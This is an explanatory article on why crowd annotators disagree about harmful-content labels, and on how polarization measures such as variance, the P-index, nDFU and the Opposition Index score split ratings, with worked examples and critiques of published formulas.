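# Polarized disagreement in crowd labels of harmful content: noise, ambiguity or contested meaning

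## Why annotators disagree about harmful content

Software that detects hate speech, insults or unsafe chatbot replies learns from examples that people have labelled. Several people, called annotators, usually label each example, or item, and their labels often conflict. Sometimes the ratings spread across the scale, and sometimes they split into two opposed groups with little in between. Researchers disagree on whether such a split reflects careless work, unclear text or a real difference over what counts as harm.

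One such item is an April Fools' Day tweet joking that Donald Trump must love the only day of the year on which "#FakeNews is acceptable". Six annotators rated its offensiveness on a scale of 0 (not offensive), 1 (maybe) and 2 (offensive). Three chose 0 and three chose 2. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give it as an example of opposing stances.

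The annotators may have disagreed because the tweet is ambiguous. "Fake news" was Trump's own phrase for hostile press coverage, so the joke can mock Trump for favoring falsehoods or borrow his complaint to mock journalists, and annotators who picture different targets are rating different jokes. Zhang and Çöltekin prefer to explain the disagreement as contested meaning, with some annotators seeing contempt for a political figure and others seeing legitimate satire. Their explanation is an inference from the tweet's wording, and careless annotation would explain the six numbers equally well. One or two annotators may have reacted to Trump's name, or clicked anything to reach the next item.

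The ratings come from *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), where annotators judged whether a post could be considered "offensive to anyone". An annotator who found the joke harmless but could imagine a Trump supporter taking offence should arguably have answered yes. On that reading of the question, the three zeros are the mistakes, whatever those annotators felt about the joke.

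### From several labels to one

To collect crowd labels, a research team uploads items to a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, writes instructions and a list of permitted answers, and pays workers for each batch they complete. Sap and colleagues collected labels for 44,671 posts this way, from workers in the United States and Canada. They planned three annotations per post, though the April Fools tweet has six. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual number as three to five. Cost is an obvious reason to use so few. Civil Comments, the collection used in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), holds about two million news comments, so one more annotator per comment means about two million more judgements. The permitted answers also vary, from a plain yes or no to a five-point scale running from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

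The team then reduces the labels for each item to one. Majority vote, the usual method, keeps the answer that most annotators gave. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes this as overruling the rest. Ties need another rule. Averaging avoids ties but can produce odd results. For the April Fools tweet, the average is 1 ("maybe"), which none of the six annotators chose.

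Machine learning researchers call the resulting labels the ground truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it could mean a direct measurement at ground level as opposed to an interpretation of data collected from afar. Crowd labels rest only on interpretation, but researchers still use them to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels, and its accuracy in testing is the share of outputs that match.

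These labels also reach systems whose builders never saw the original ratings. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, was trained on human annotations and became a standard tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used its scores to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter the models' training data in 29. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but the published safety scores and filtered training data will outlast it.

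### Four causes

Conflicting labels on an item can come from noise, meaning slips, inattention or random answering. For example, an annotator on their two-hundredth comment might click the wrong button and mark "Thanks, see you Tuesday" as toxic. The same person would probably mark the comment harmless if they saw it again.

An ambiguous item can be read in more than one way. "They should all be put down" is vicious if it refers to refugees but only blunt if it refers to rabid dogs. Annotators who can't see the rest of the thread have to guess which is meant, and two people with the same views about harm can guess differently.

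A subjective item has a clear meaning, but annotators judge it by different standards. Everyone understands "Only an idiot would vote for this budget", but some annotators regard it as ordinary political talk and others as a personal insult. Each group would give its same answer again next month.

A mislabelled item has labels that are wrong under the definition in the instructions. If the instructions limit toxicity to attacks on people and two of five annotators mark "This phone is garbage" as toxic, those two labels are errors, even if the annotators sincerely dislike the comment. Mislabelling overlaps with noise because a misclick can also produce a wrong label. But an annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same error repeatedly, so consistency alone does not make a label correct.

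*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) divides the causes of disagreement more finely, based on a survey of the literature on toxicity labelling. The causes include differences in background, reliance on swear words as a shortcut, unfamiliar slang, missing context and vague instructions. The paper shows these causes as overlapping. Several can apply to counterspeech, a comment that answers someone else's abuse. Annotators may imagine different preceding comments, the instructions may not cover the case, and the reply may quote the words it condemns.

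All four causes can therefore affect the ratings of a single item. Of the three annotators who gave the April Fools tweet a 2, one may have made a mistake, another may have taken the joke as a jab at journalists, and the third may think it disrespectful to mock a president. One of the annotators who gave it a 0 may have overlooked the words "to anyone".

Such cases are hard to sort afterwards, even for people who know the data well. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about reasoning over toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed the disagreements and classified each as an error, a difference in perspective, a case where all the answers were correct, a consequence of an earlier disagreement, or none of these. Many were difficult to classify because disagreements over separate questions about the same comment often depended on one another.

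### Shape and cause

None of this determines how the ratings are distributed. Suppose ten annotators rate two comments from 0 to 4. The first comment receives two ratings at each point on the scale, and the second receives five 0s and five 4s. Both average 2, but the first shows scattered disagreement and the second shows polarized disagreement.

Individual ratings show the shape of their distribution, and scores such as nDFU and the Opposition Index measure it, but the shape alone doesn't establish why annotators disagree. They can split into two camps because they differ in how they read a comment, what they consider offensive or how they understand the instructions. When there are few annotators, random mistakes can also produce a split. Conversely, a purely subjective item can produce scattered ratings if people's standards differ by small degrees.

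Writers on the subject often conflate how annotators rate an item with what they think about it. Zhang and Çöltekin place the April Fools tweet under the heading "Opposing stances", which describes what annotators think, but the evidence for this is mainly the pattern of their ratings. They also warn that a few deviant annotators can make an item look more polarized than it is.

When only three annotators label each item, the pattern of their votes is especially weak evidence of why they disagreed. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that many of these splits reflect different thresholds for hate speech, but they concede that a two-to-one vote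 could also mean that one annotator misread the post.

### What agreement coefficients leave out

Papers that introduce a dataset usually report disagreement as an agreement coefficient, a single number for the whole collection. A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, averaged over pairs of ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, averaged over all pairs of ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa also correct for chance, in slightly different ways.

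Agreement scores for harmful content tend to be modest. Sap and colleagues report an alpha of 0.51 for offensiveness, with pairs of workers agreeing 76% of the time. Sang and Stanton cite an alpha of 0.29 from a study of hateful tweets and a kappa of only 0.46 for professional moderators.

You cannot tell from a modest alpha which items divided the annotators. Suppose two datasets each have 18 comments, labeled "harmful" or "harmless" by six annotators. In dataset A, the annotators are unanimous on eight comments, four harmful and four harmless, and split three to three on the other ten. In dataset B, every comment has exactly one dissenter, who disagrees with a "harmful" majority on nine comments and a "harmless" majority on the other nine. In both datasets, a third of the pairs of labels on the same comment conflict and half of all labels are "harmful". Alpha is therefore 0.34 for both,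 even though dataset A has ten comments like the April Fools tweet and dataset B has none.

Alpha doesn't show why annotators disagree either, since a careless error and a sincere judgment add the same amount to Dₒ. It also depends on how common each answer is across the dataset. When Sap and colleagues asked whether a post's author belonged to the group it mentioned, workers agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.17, partly because so few answers were "yes". Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, add that the general spread of ratings can hide a minority of annotators who consistently notice something the others miss, such as coded language aimed at their own group.

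### Error or information

Majority vote discards the same details. A comment gets the label "toxic" whether 51 of 100 annotators call it toxic or all 100 do. A developer who sees only the label cannot tell a nearly even vote from a unanimous one. When the vote is 51 to 49, a classifier tested against the label is marked wrong for giving the answer that 49 annotators gave.

Nobody can undo this later unless the team has kept the disaggregated labels, which are each annotator's separate labels. Högberg and colleagues describe a similar case in a well-known mushroom dataset. Its creators labeled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record survives of which species these were.

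On the older view, disagreement is error, so the loss is small. Suppose an item has a right answer, each annotator finds it more often than not, and the annotators err independently. The majority will then be right more often than a typical individual, and adding annotators will make it more reliable. Some statistical models refine this idea by estimating how error-prone each annotator is.

Crowd workers do make errors. For one part of DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 annotators and removed 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Annotators also answer the wrong question if they apply a personal standard when a platform needs to know whether a comment breaks its written rule.

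*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recent safety test for language models, follows this reasoning closely. Five AI models judged each item against a specific written rule, and the team kept only the items on which at least four gave the same verdict. Ten human annotators per item then checked a sample against the same rule. Individual annotators matched the label 88.1% of the time on the simplest questions but 72.6% on chatbot replies that the team had deliberately placed near the rule's boundary. Majority votes matched the label on 82.7% of those replies, with five-to-five ties counted as failures, so voting evidently removed some individual error. Even with a precise rule, the majority failed to match the label on about one reply in six, and the figures don't show whether the people or the models had misapplied the rule.

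On the newer view, not every item has one right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that there is one for a question such as whether an image contains a bird. But there may be no fact about whether a comment is toxic beyond how people judge it. If so, the proportion of annotators who object is what should be measured, and majority vote rounds it to zero or one. Plank uses the term "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. Plank still counts attention slips as errors, and describes separating them from genuine variation as an unsolved problem.

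If careless clicks caused the tie over the April Fools tweet, several hundred more annotators should move the vote clearly towards one answer. If the public is divided over jokes about presidents, the vote should stay near half however many people take part, and any single label will depend on who happened to be working that day. A persistent tie would still not prove that annotators hold different standards, since a joke with two meanings could also produce one. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to narrow the possibilities. Giving annotators more context, expertise and time should remove some of the disagreement but leave the part that comes from differing opinions.

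## Measures of polarization on a single item

Agreement coefficients average over a whole dataset, so finding the divided items requires a score for each item. In this version of the earlier example, ten annotators rate the toxicity of the evenly split comment and the evenly scattered one from 1 to 5. The counts of each rating, from lowest to highest, are 5,0,0,0,5 and 2,2,2,2,2. A third comment has counts of 3,0,4,0,3. Any sensible measure should rank the first comment as the most polarized. The measures researchers use differ on which of the other two is more polarized, because they are based on different ideas of polarization.

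### Variance

The most familiar candidate is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean:

σ² = (1/n) Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

Here n is the number of ratings, rⱼ is the rating from annotator j, and r̄ is the mean. Zhang and Çöltekin divide by n − 1, the usual correction when estimating a population's variance from a sample. All three comments have a mean of 3. Every rating of the first comment lies two points from that mean, so its variance is 4, the largest possible on this scale. The flat histogram has a variance of 2 and the three-peaked one 2.4.

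Variance often rises with polarization because opposed groups tend to choose ratings that are far apart. But it doesn't measure whether the middle of the scale is empty. If five annotators choose 2 on a five-point scale, five choose 4 and nobody chooses 3, the variance is only 1, half that of a flat histogram.

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, describe two distributions of 100 opinions for which variance gives the wrong polarization ranking. The scale has five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first distribution has counts of 40, 11, 28, 19 and 2, with one large group at an extreme and another at the neutral point. The second has counts of 7, 38, 8, 37 and 10, with a large group on each side of neutral. Koudenburg and colleagues expect people to see only the second as polarized, but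 the first has the higher variance (1.52, compared with 1.43).

They also point out that a few ratings at the far end of a lopsided distribution greatly increase its spread. If nine annotators rate a comment 1 and one rates it 5, perhaps by a misclick, the variance is 1.44, which is higher than for the even split between 2 and 4.

Finally, variance treats all steps on the scale as equal. On a scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", raters who choose 1 and 2 disagree about whether a comment is toxic at all, whereas raters who choose 4 and 5 disagree only about how toxic it is.

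### The share of variance between groups

Variance ignores who gave which rating. If the annotators belong to known groups, an analyst can divide it into a part that lies between the groups and a part that lies within them. The share between groups, which statisticians call eta squared, is

share = Σ n_g (r̄_g − r̄)² / Σ (rⱼ − r̄)²

where n_g is the size of group g and r̄_g is its mean rating. The sum on top runs over groups and the sum below runs over individual ratings.

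Suppose one group of five rates a comment 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and another rates it 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. The group means are 1.4 and 4.6, each 1.6 away from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between groups is 1.6² = 2.56. The variance within each group is 0.24. The total variance is 2.8, of which 91% is between the groups.

Annotators can disagree sharply even when the share is low. Suppose the comment with five 1s and five 5s got its 1s from three women and two men, and its 5s from two women and three men. The women's mean is 2.6 and the men's is 3.4, so gender accounts for only 4% of the variance, even though the ratings are as polarized as they can be.

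A high share of variance between groups can also mislead. If an analyst sorts the ratings in the flat histogram and splits them into a lower five (1,1,2,2,3) and an upper five (3,4,4,5,5), the group means are 1.8 and 4.2. The variance between the groups is then 1.2² = 1.44 out of a total of 2, or 72%, even though the ratings form no camps. Splitting a single-peaked histogram with counts 1,2,4,2,1 in the same way puts 53% of the variance between the halves.

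Grouping annotators by their ratings of an item guarantees that the groups will differ in those ratings. The groups therefore have to be formed without using those ratings, for example from a questionnaire that annotators filled in beforehand or from their labels on other comments. Even then, some of the variance between groups is due to chance. Randomly splitting ten ratings into two groups of five puts 11% of the variance between the groups on average.

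### The P-index

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, call an item highly polarized when each group of annotators agrees internally but the groups choose different answers. If members of the same group also disagree with one another, the item has low agreement but no polarization under this definition.

Their polarization index, or P-index, starts from a measure of agreement based on the chi-squared statistic. For a set of labels G, this statistic compares the observed count of each label with the count that an even split would produce:

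χ²(G) = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Dividing by the number of labels in the set gives the agreement, a(G) = χ²(G)/n. For a yes-or-no label, this runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The P-index of item i, with its annotators divided into k groups, is then

P(i) = (1/k) Σ a(Gᵢʷ) × (1 − a(Gᵢ))

where Gᵢʷ is the set of labels from group w and Gᵢ is the set of all labels on the item. In words, it is the average agreement within groups multiplied by the disagreement overall. The paper prints the agreement formula as 1 − χ²/n, but this must be a slip, since it would give unanimous annotators a score of 0. The paper's description and its worked examples both fit χ²/n.

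In one of those examples, three annotators in the first group label a message 1,0,0 and three in the second label it 1,1,1. An even split of the first group would be 1.5 of each label, so χ² is 1/3, and dividing it by the three labels gives an agreement of 0.11. The second group is unanimous, so its agreement is 1. All six labels together split four to two, which also gives an agreement of 0.11. The P-index is the average of the two groups' agreements, 0.56, multiplied by one minus the overall agreement, 0.89, which gives 0.49. If the first group had labeled the message 0,0,0, the P-index would have been 1.

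With two possible labels, a(G) is the square of the margin between their shares. Suppose two groups of seven both vote six to one that a message is hateful. The margin is 5/7 within each group and overall, so every agreement score is 0.51 and the P-index is 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. The item gets a quarter of the maximum even though the two groups voted identically, so a low but positive P-index is not evidence that the groups differ.

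Small groups also make the scores coarse. The agreement of three annotators on a yes-or-no label can only be 1 or 0.11. The formula must be changed for longer scales, because a unanimous group on a five-point scale would get an agreement of 4 rather than 1. It also ignores the order of the points, so ratings of 1 and 2 count as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Akhtar and colleagues applied it to yes-or-no judgements of hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotyping, where neither of these problems with longer scales arises.

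The problem described for the variance share applies here too. If you read the April Fools tweet's ratings as three noes and three yeses and group the annotators by answer, its P-index is 1. When Akhtar and colleagues don't know the annotators' backgrounds, they search for the division into groups with the highest average P-index across the dataset. The groups then depend on more than one item, but they are still derived from the labels.

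### Distance from unimodality

Often a dataset has no information about the annotators, only the histogram of their labels. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2022), in *Distance from Unimodality for the Assessment of Opinion Polarization*, define polarization as a departure from a single peak. In a unimodal histogram, the bars never get taller as you move away from the highest one. The distance from unimodality (DFU) is the largest rise that breaks this rule.

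Let fᵢ be the share of ratings at point i and let m be the point with the tallest bar. Then

dᵢ = fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ for points above m

dᵢ = fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁ for points below m

DFU = the largest dᵢ, or 0 if none is positive

DFU can never exceed 0.5, which it reaches when two separated bars hold half the ratings each. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, stretched it to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing by the height of the tallest bar:

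nDFU = DFU / fₘ

For 5,0,0,0,5, with the left-hand bar as the peak, the bars to its right are zero until the last, which rises by 0.5. Dividing this rise by the peak height of 0.5 gives an nDFU of 1. For 3,0,4,0,3, the peak is the middle bar at 0.4, and each end bar rises 0.3 above its empty neighbour, so nDFU is 0.75. For 2,2,2,2,2, all bars are the same height, so nDFU is 0.

A remark in the 2024 paper contradicts the last result. Pavlopoulos and Likas write there that nDFU equals 1 when at least two non-adjacent bars are equally tall, and give uniform distributions as an example. But their own formula gives 0 for them, and their 2022 paper states that they treat uniform distributions as unpolarized. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of five measures, also reports 0. nDFU reaches 1 only when the second peak is as tall as the first and stands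 next to an empty bar.

The published formulas have smaller faults that matter when implementing them. The equation in both papers omits the bars at the ends of the scale, so it would give 5,0,0,0,5 a score of 0. The step-by-step algorithm in the 2024 paper includes the highest point but still omits the lowest, so if followed literally, it gives six 1s and four 5s a score of 0.67 but four 1s and six 5s a score of 0. The later version by Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos includes every bar except the peak, but it needs a floor at 0 because all the differences are negative when a histogram has one clear peak.

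Even a correct version of nDFU has odd properties. It depends on the largest single step between neighbouring bars, so it falls when a camp spreads over two adjacent points. The histogram 3,2,0,2,3 has two equal camps and an empty middle, but its largest step is 2 ratings and its peak is 3, so nDFU is 0.67. The value can also depend on how the program breaks a tie for the tallest bar. For 4,0,0,2,4, nDFU is 0.5 if the program takes the left bar as the peak and 1 if it takes the right one.

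One rating can also change the score a lot. If one annotator of the flat comment changes their rating from 2 to 1, the counts become 3,1,2,2,2 and nDFU rises from 0 to 0.33. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos consider nDFU undefined for two ratings and arguably only marginally useful for three.

More importantly, nDFU ignores how far apart the peaks are. Pavlopoulos and Likas intended this. In their 2022 paper, they imagine a post that half the raters find very positive and half very negative. If the second half had found it neutral instead, they argue, opinion would still be polarized, because the raters would still form two clusters. So five 1s and five 3s have an nDFU of 1, just like five 1s and five 5s.

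### The Opposition Index

Zhang and Çöltekin start from the idea that annotators oppose each other when they take opposite ends of the scale. They divide the scale into a low, a middle and a high segment and compute the share of ratings in each. On a three-point scale each point is its own segment. On a five-point scale the two lowest points count as low and the two highest as high. The Opposition Index is

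2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The score is based on the smaller of the two shares of annotators at the ends of the scale, because one annotator against nine shows little polarization. That share can be at most one half, so multiplying it by 2 makes the maximum score 1. The last term lowers the score when annotators choose the middle.

For 5,0,0,0,5, each end holds half the ratings, so the index is 1. The flat histogram has 0.4 of the ratings at each end and 0.2 in the middle, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. For 3,0,4,0,3, the index is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36.

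Zhang and Çöltekin designed the index for items with about five ratings, too few for statistical tests of bimodality. Because it pools neighbouring points, it is less sensitive than nDFU to small changes in ratings. If one annotator of the flat comment switches from 2 to 1, the index stays at 0.64 because both ratings count as "low". An odd number of annotators can't split evenly, so the index can't exceed 0.8 for five ratings. One of Zhang and Çöltekin's examples, a comment condemning men who call their girlfriends insulting names, reaches this maximum with ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 on a three-point scale.

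Pooling also hides the gaps in a histogram that distinguish opposing camps from ordinary scatter. When the two ends are equally large, the formula reduces to (1 − P_mid)², so the score depends only on the share of labels in the middle. A comment with counts of 1,2,4,2,1 has a single peak in the middle and tails on both sides, as we would expect from ordinary variation around a shared judgement. It scores 0.36, the same as 3,0,4,0,3, where gaps separate the groups at the ends from the middle. Zhang and Çöltekin correctly note that consensus at one end or in the middle scores 0, but a histogram with a single peak can still score well above 0.

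The scores also depend on the length of the scale. Ratings spread evenly over three points give an Opposition Index of 0.44, compared with 0.64 over five points, because the midpoint is a third of the shorter scale but only a fifth of the longer one. Zhang and Çöltekin use data with three-point scales for offensiveness and hate speech and a five-point scale for toxicity, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

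### Two older measures

Political scientists often use an agreement measure that Cees van der Eijk proposed in 2001. *What polarizes citizens?* applies it to 817 survey questions from a German online panel. The measure breaks the histogram of ratings into layers in which every occupied point has the same number of ratings. It scores each layer by whether the occupied points lie next to each other and how many points are empty, then averages the scores, weighted by the number of ratings in each layer. The result is 1 when everyone chooses the same point, 0 for a flat histogram and −1 for an even split between the two ends.

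Di Martino and colleagues found that van der Eijk's measure is very sensitive to the distance between peaks. In their simulated data, it failed to detect a visibly two-peaked distribution until they moved the peaks further apart. Likewise, in the ten-rating examples, five 2s and five 4s score about 0.17, slightly more agreement than a flat histogram.

The bimodality coefficient comes from the manual of a statistics program, SAS. It combines skewness γ, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, with kurtosis κ, a measure of how heavy its tails are:

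BC = (γ² + 1) / κ

Analysts compare the bimodality coefficient with a benchmark of about 0.55, the value for a continuous uniform distribution, and treat higher values as a sign of two or more peaks. Because skewness is in the numerator, skewed distributions with one peak can be misclassified as bimodal, and Di Martino and colleagues found that they often are. This is a serious problem for toxicity data, because many comments are plainly harmless and get only a few high ratings.

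With few ratings, the small-sample version of the formula gives nearly useless results. Ten ratings divided evenly between 1 and 5 score 0.57, barely above the benchmark, while nine 1s and a single 5 score higher, at 0.77. Five ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 score 0.29, which is below the benchmark and so indicates a single peak.

### How experts judge the same shapes

To choose between these definitions, Koudenburg and colleagues surveyed polarization researchers. They invited 294, and 60 took part, 47 of them political scientists. Each participant saw fifteen histograms, each showing 100 opinions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They scored each histogram from 0 ("not at all polarized") to 100 ("completely polarized").

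Pavlopoulos and Likas averaged the scores for each histogram and compared the averages with their own measure. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship, was 0.89 for DFU and 0.90 for nDFU. These correlations are strong for a formula they had not fitted to the data, but they come from only fifteen histograms.

The comparison with experts shows that nDFU broadly matches their judgments of a chart's shape. The experts saw only the bars, without the comments or any information about who had answered or why. They could not have judged whether a split came from ambiguity, values or carelessness, so their agreement with nDFU can't validate it as a test for any of these. Pavlopoulos and Likas acknowledge this in the 2024 paper, writing that nDFU estimates polarization but "does not suggest its cause".

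Koudenburg and colleagues had also shown the experts three examples with the answers filled in. Two were unanimous and scored 0, and the third was an even split between the extremes and scored 100. Because the experts were given these endpoints, their judgements are more informative about the distributions in between.

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) also infer that nDFU works even when an item has ten or fewer annotations, but their test has no bearing on histograms built from so few ratings. They recomputed the correlation using smaller panels, from 50 experts down to three, and found that it stayed high but became less stable. This reduced the number of experts looking at each histogram, but every histogram still contained 100 opinions.

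Koudenburg and colleagues used the scores differently, to build an index of their own. They excluded two researchers who seemed to have misunderstood the task and fitted weights to the judgements of the other 58. Their index considers every pair of opinions and gives each pair a weight according to where its two members stand. With pₖ for the share of ratings at point k, it works out as roughly

P = 400 p₁p₅ + 273 (p₁p₄ + p₂p₅) + 216 p₂p₄

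Pairs on the same side of the neutral point get no weight. When Koudenburg and colleagues allowed such pairs to count, the best-fitting weights were still zero. The fitted index typically differed from the experts' average by 7.6 points out of 100, or by 9.6 when they predicted each histogram from the other fourteen. The difference was 11.4 points for Van der Eijk's measure and 27.9 for the standard deviation when put on the same scale.

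The standard deviation may not perform as badly as these figures suggest. Pavlopoulos and Likas report a correlation of −0.12 between it and the experts' scores, which would mean the two are almost unrelated. But Koudenburg and colleagues found that it overestimated the experts' scores for mildly polarized histograms and was about right for highly polarized ones, which implies that the two rise together. *A Polarized Discourse*, which asked people to guess how ten Australians would divide on an issue, also found correlations of about 0.88 between the standard deviation and the expert-weighted index. The −0.12 is hard to reconcile with either result. The standard deviation's main problem seems to be that it scores scattered opinions too high.

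### Why the measures disagree

The table gives the scores for the three original comments and four variations, each with ten ratings. The last column shows the index that Koudenburg and colleagues fitted to the expert judgements.

| Counts at 1 to 5 | Variance | nDFU | Opposition Index | Expert-weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,0,0,0,5 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2,2,2,2,2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.64 | 46 |
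| 3,0,4,0,3 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 1,2,4,2,1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 24 |
| 3,2,0,2,3 | 2.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 77 |
| 0,5,0,5,0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 54 |
| 5,0,5,0,0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

nDFU and the Opposition Index rank the flat histogram and the three-peaked one (3,0,4,0,3) in opposite order. nDFU detects gaps, and the three-peaked histogram has two while the flat one has none. The Opposition Index counts annotators on opposite sides of the scale, of whom the flat histogram has eight and the three-peaked one six. The three-peaked comment is more polarized if polarization means that ratings gather in separate camps, even though its largest camp is the moderate one, but the flat comment is more polarized if it means that many annotators take opposite sides.

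For a flat histogram, the expert-weighted index agrees with the Opposition Index rather than with nDFU, even though nDFU has a correlation of 0.90 with the same experts' judgments. The index's value of 46 is only a prediction from the fitted weights, so it doesn't prove that experts would call flat ratings half polarized. But it suggests that nDFU could differ greatly from expert judgments on particular shapes despite the high correlation.

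The measures disagree most on the distribution 5,0,5,0,0, where nDFU is at its maximum and the Opposition Index is 0. Koudenburg and colleagues found that 77% of the experts who explained their judgements mentioned clustering, while 39% mentioned distance between groups and 43% mentioned extreme positions. Pavlopoulos and Likas take this as evidence that the existence of clusters, not the distance between them, creates the impression of polarization. The fitted weights are evidence against this, since two clusters on the same side of neutral contribute nothing.

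The experts' scale may be the wrong guide for harmful content, however, because the midpoint between "not toxic" and "extremely toxic" already means that a comment is toxic to some degree, while the midpoint between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" is neutral. If five annotators choose 1 and five choose 3, they may disagree about whether there is anything wrong with the comment, which is what a moderator needs to know. The Opposition Index counts the 3s as neutral and so misses this disagreement. Its result would be much easier to defend on a scale with a neutral midpoint.

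An item that scores high on both nDFU and the Opposition Index has a gap in its ratings and a substantial share of them at each end, which comes close to what most people mean by polarized. When only one score is high, the histogram is more informative than either score.

### Labels with only two values

In many datasets, annotators choose between two answers, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The distribution then depends on a single number, the share p who answered "toxic". Its variance is p(1 − p). If "not toxic" counts as the low end and "toxic" as the high end, the Opposition Index is twice the minority's share. nDFU is always 0, because there can be no gap between two adjacent bars. The bimodality coefficient, in its basic form, is always 1. The first two scores therefore measure only how evenly annotators divided, the last two are constant, and none of the four can distinguish scattered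 from polarized disagreement.

The distinction disappears when annotators have to answer yes or no. For the first comment, the five annotators who chose 1 would say no and the five who chose 5 would say yes. For the flat comment, those at 1 and 2 would say no and those at 4 and 5 would say yes. If the two at 3 split, both votes would be five to five. Koudenburg and colleagues cite a similar criticism of surveys that treat a near-even vote as evidence of a divided society, which is that a forced choice between two sides makes people look more polarized than they are.

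The P-index and the variance share still work on such labels because they compare groups and don't depend on the histogram's shape. Without groups fixed in advance, a five-to-five vote shows only that the annotators were evenly split.

A longer scale doesn't always avoid the problem. Raters of Civil Comments, a collection of news comments, could choose "not toxic", "hard to say", "toxic" or "very toxic". Pavlopoulos and Likas report that 68.7% of the ratings were "not toxic", 29.4% "toxic", 1.5% "very toxic" and only 0.5% "hard to say". The histogram bar between "not toxic" and "toxic" is therefore nearly always empty, and almost any disagreement about whether a comment is toxic appears as two separate peaks. If five raters choose "not toxic" and one chooses "toxic", nDFU is 0.2. Pavlopoulos and Likas call 0 a natural but adjustable threshold for polarization, and by that standard a single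 dissenter makes the comment polarized. Without the "hard to say" option, the same six votes would have an nDFU of 0.

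## What probability and simulation show about small annotator counts

Each item usually gets only three to five ratings, so very different groups of people can produce the same ratings. This is easiest to see with a yes-or-no label.

### Coin flips and camps

Two large hypothetical pools of annotators label the same comment "toxic" or "not toxic". In the first pool, nobody has a view and everyone chooses by flipping a coin. In the second, half are certain that the comment is toxic and half are certain that it isn't. A researcher draws five people at random from one pool and records one label from each.

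Every label has an even chance of being "toxic" in both cases. With the coin flippers the chance comes from the coin, and with the camps it comes from the draw, since the researcher is equally likely to pick a member of either camp. The probability of getting k "toxic" labels from n annotators is therefore the same for both pools:

P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.5ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For five annotators, 6.25% of samples are unanimous, 31.25% split four to one, and 62.5% split three to two, counting splits in either direction. Drawing 500 people instead of five would not help distinguish the two pools, because each possible split would still be as likely in one pool as in the other.

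*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. The paper studies people choosing the better of two chatbot replies, but the mathematics applies to any choice between two answers. Suppose "toxic" is coded as +1 and "not toxic" as −1, and each annotator could answer afresh many times, giving a personal average m. Three quantities describe an item. The average of m over all annotators is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between annotators. The share of responses in which the annotator has no definite answer and picks one only because an answer is required is α. The model treats these picks as fair coin flips.

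Anonymous labels reveal μ and nothing else. Any values of τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

fit the same labels equally well. For an evenly split comment, μ is 0. The annotators could all be flipping coins between two definite answers (τ = 0, α = 0), they could form two firm camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or they could all be undecided (τ = 0, α = 1). An "unsure" button would expose the undecided annotators, but it would not separate the other two cases.

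Lopsided votes have the same problem. If 80% of labels are "toxic", μ is 0.6 and τ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.64. When τ is 0, every annotator says "toxic" four times out of five. When τ is 0.64, a fifth of the population always dissents from the rest.

Saravanan and colleagues also simulated three kinds of items, all with the same proportions of labels. The right response was to remove noise for one kind, to respect lasting differences between people for another, and to ask for more information for the third. Even with 512 anonymous labels per item, a rule for choosing among these responses did little better than guessing.

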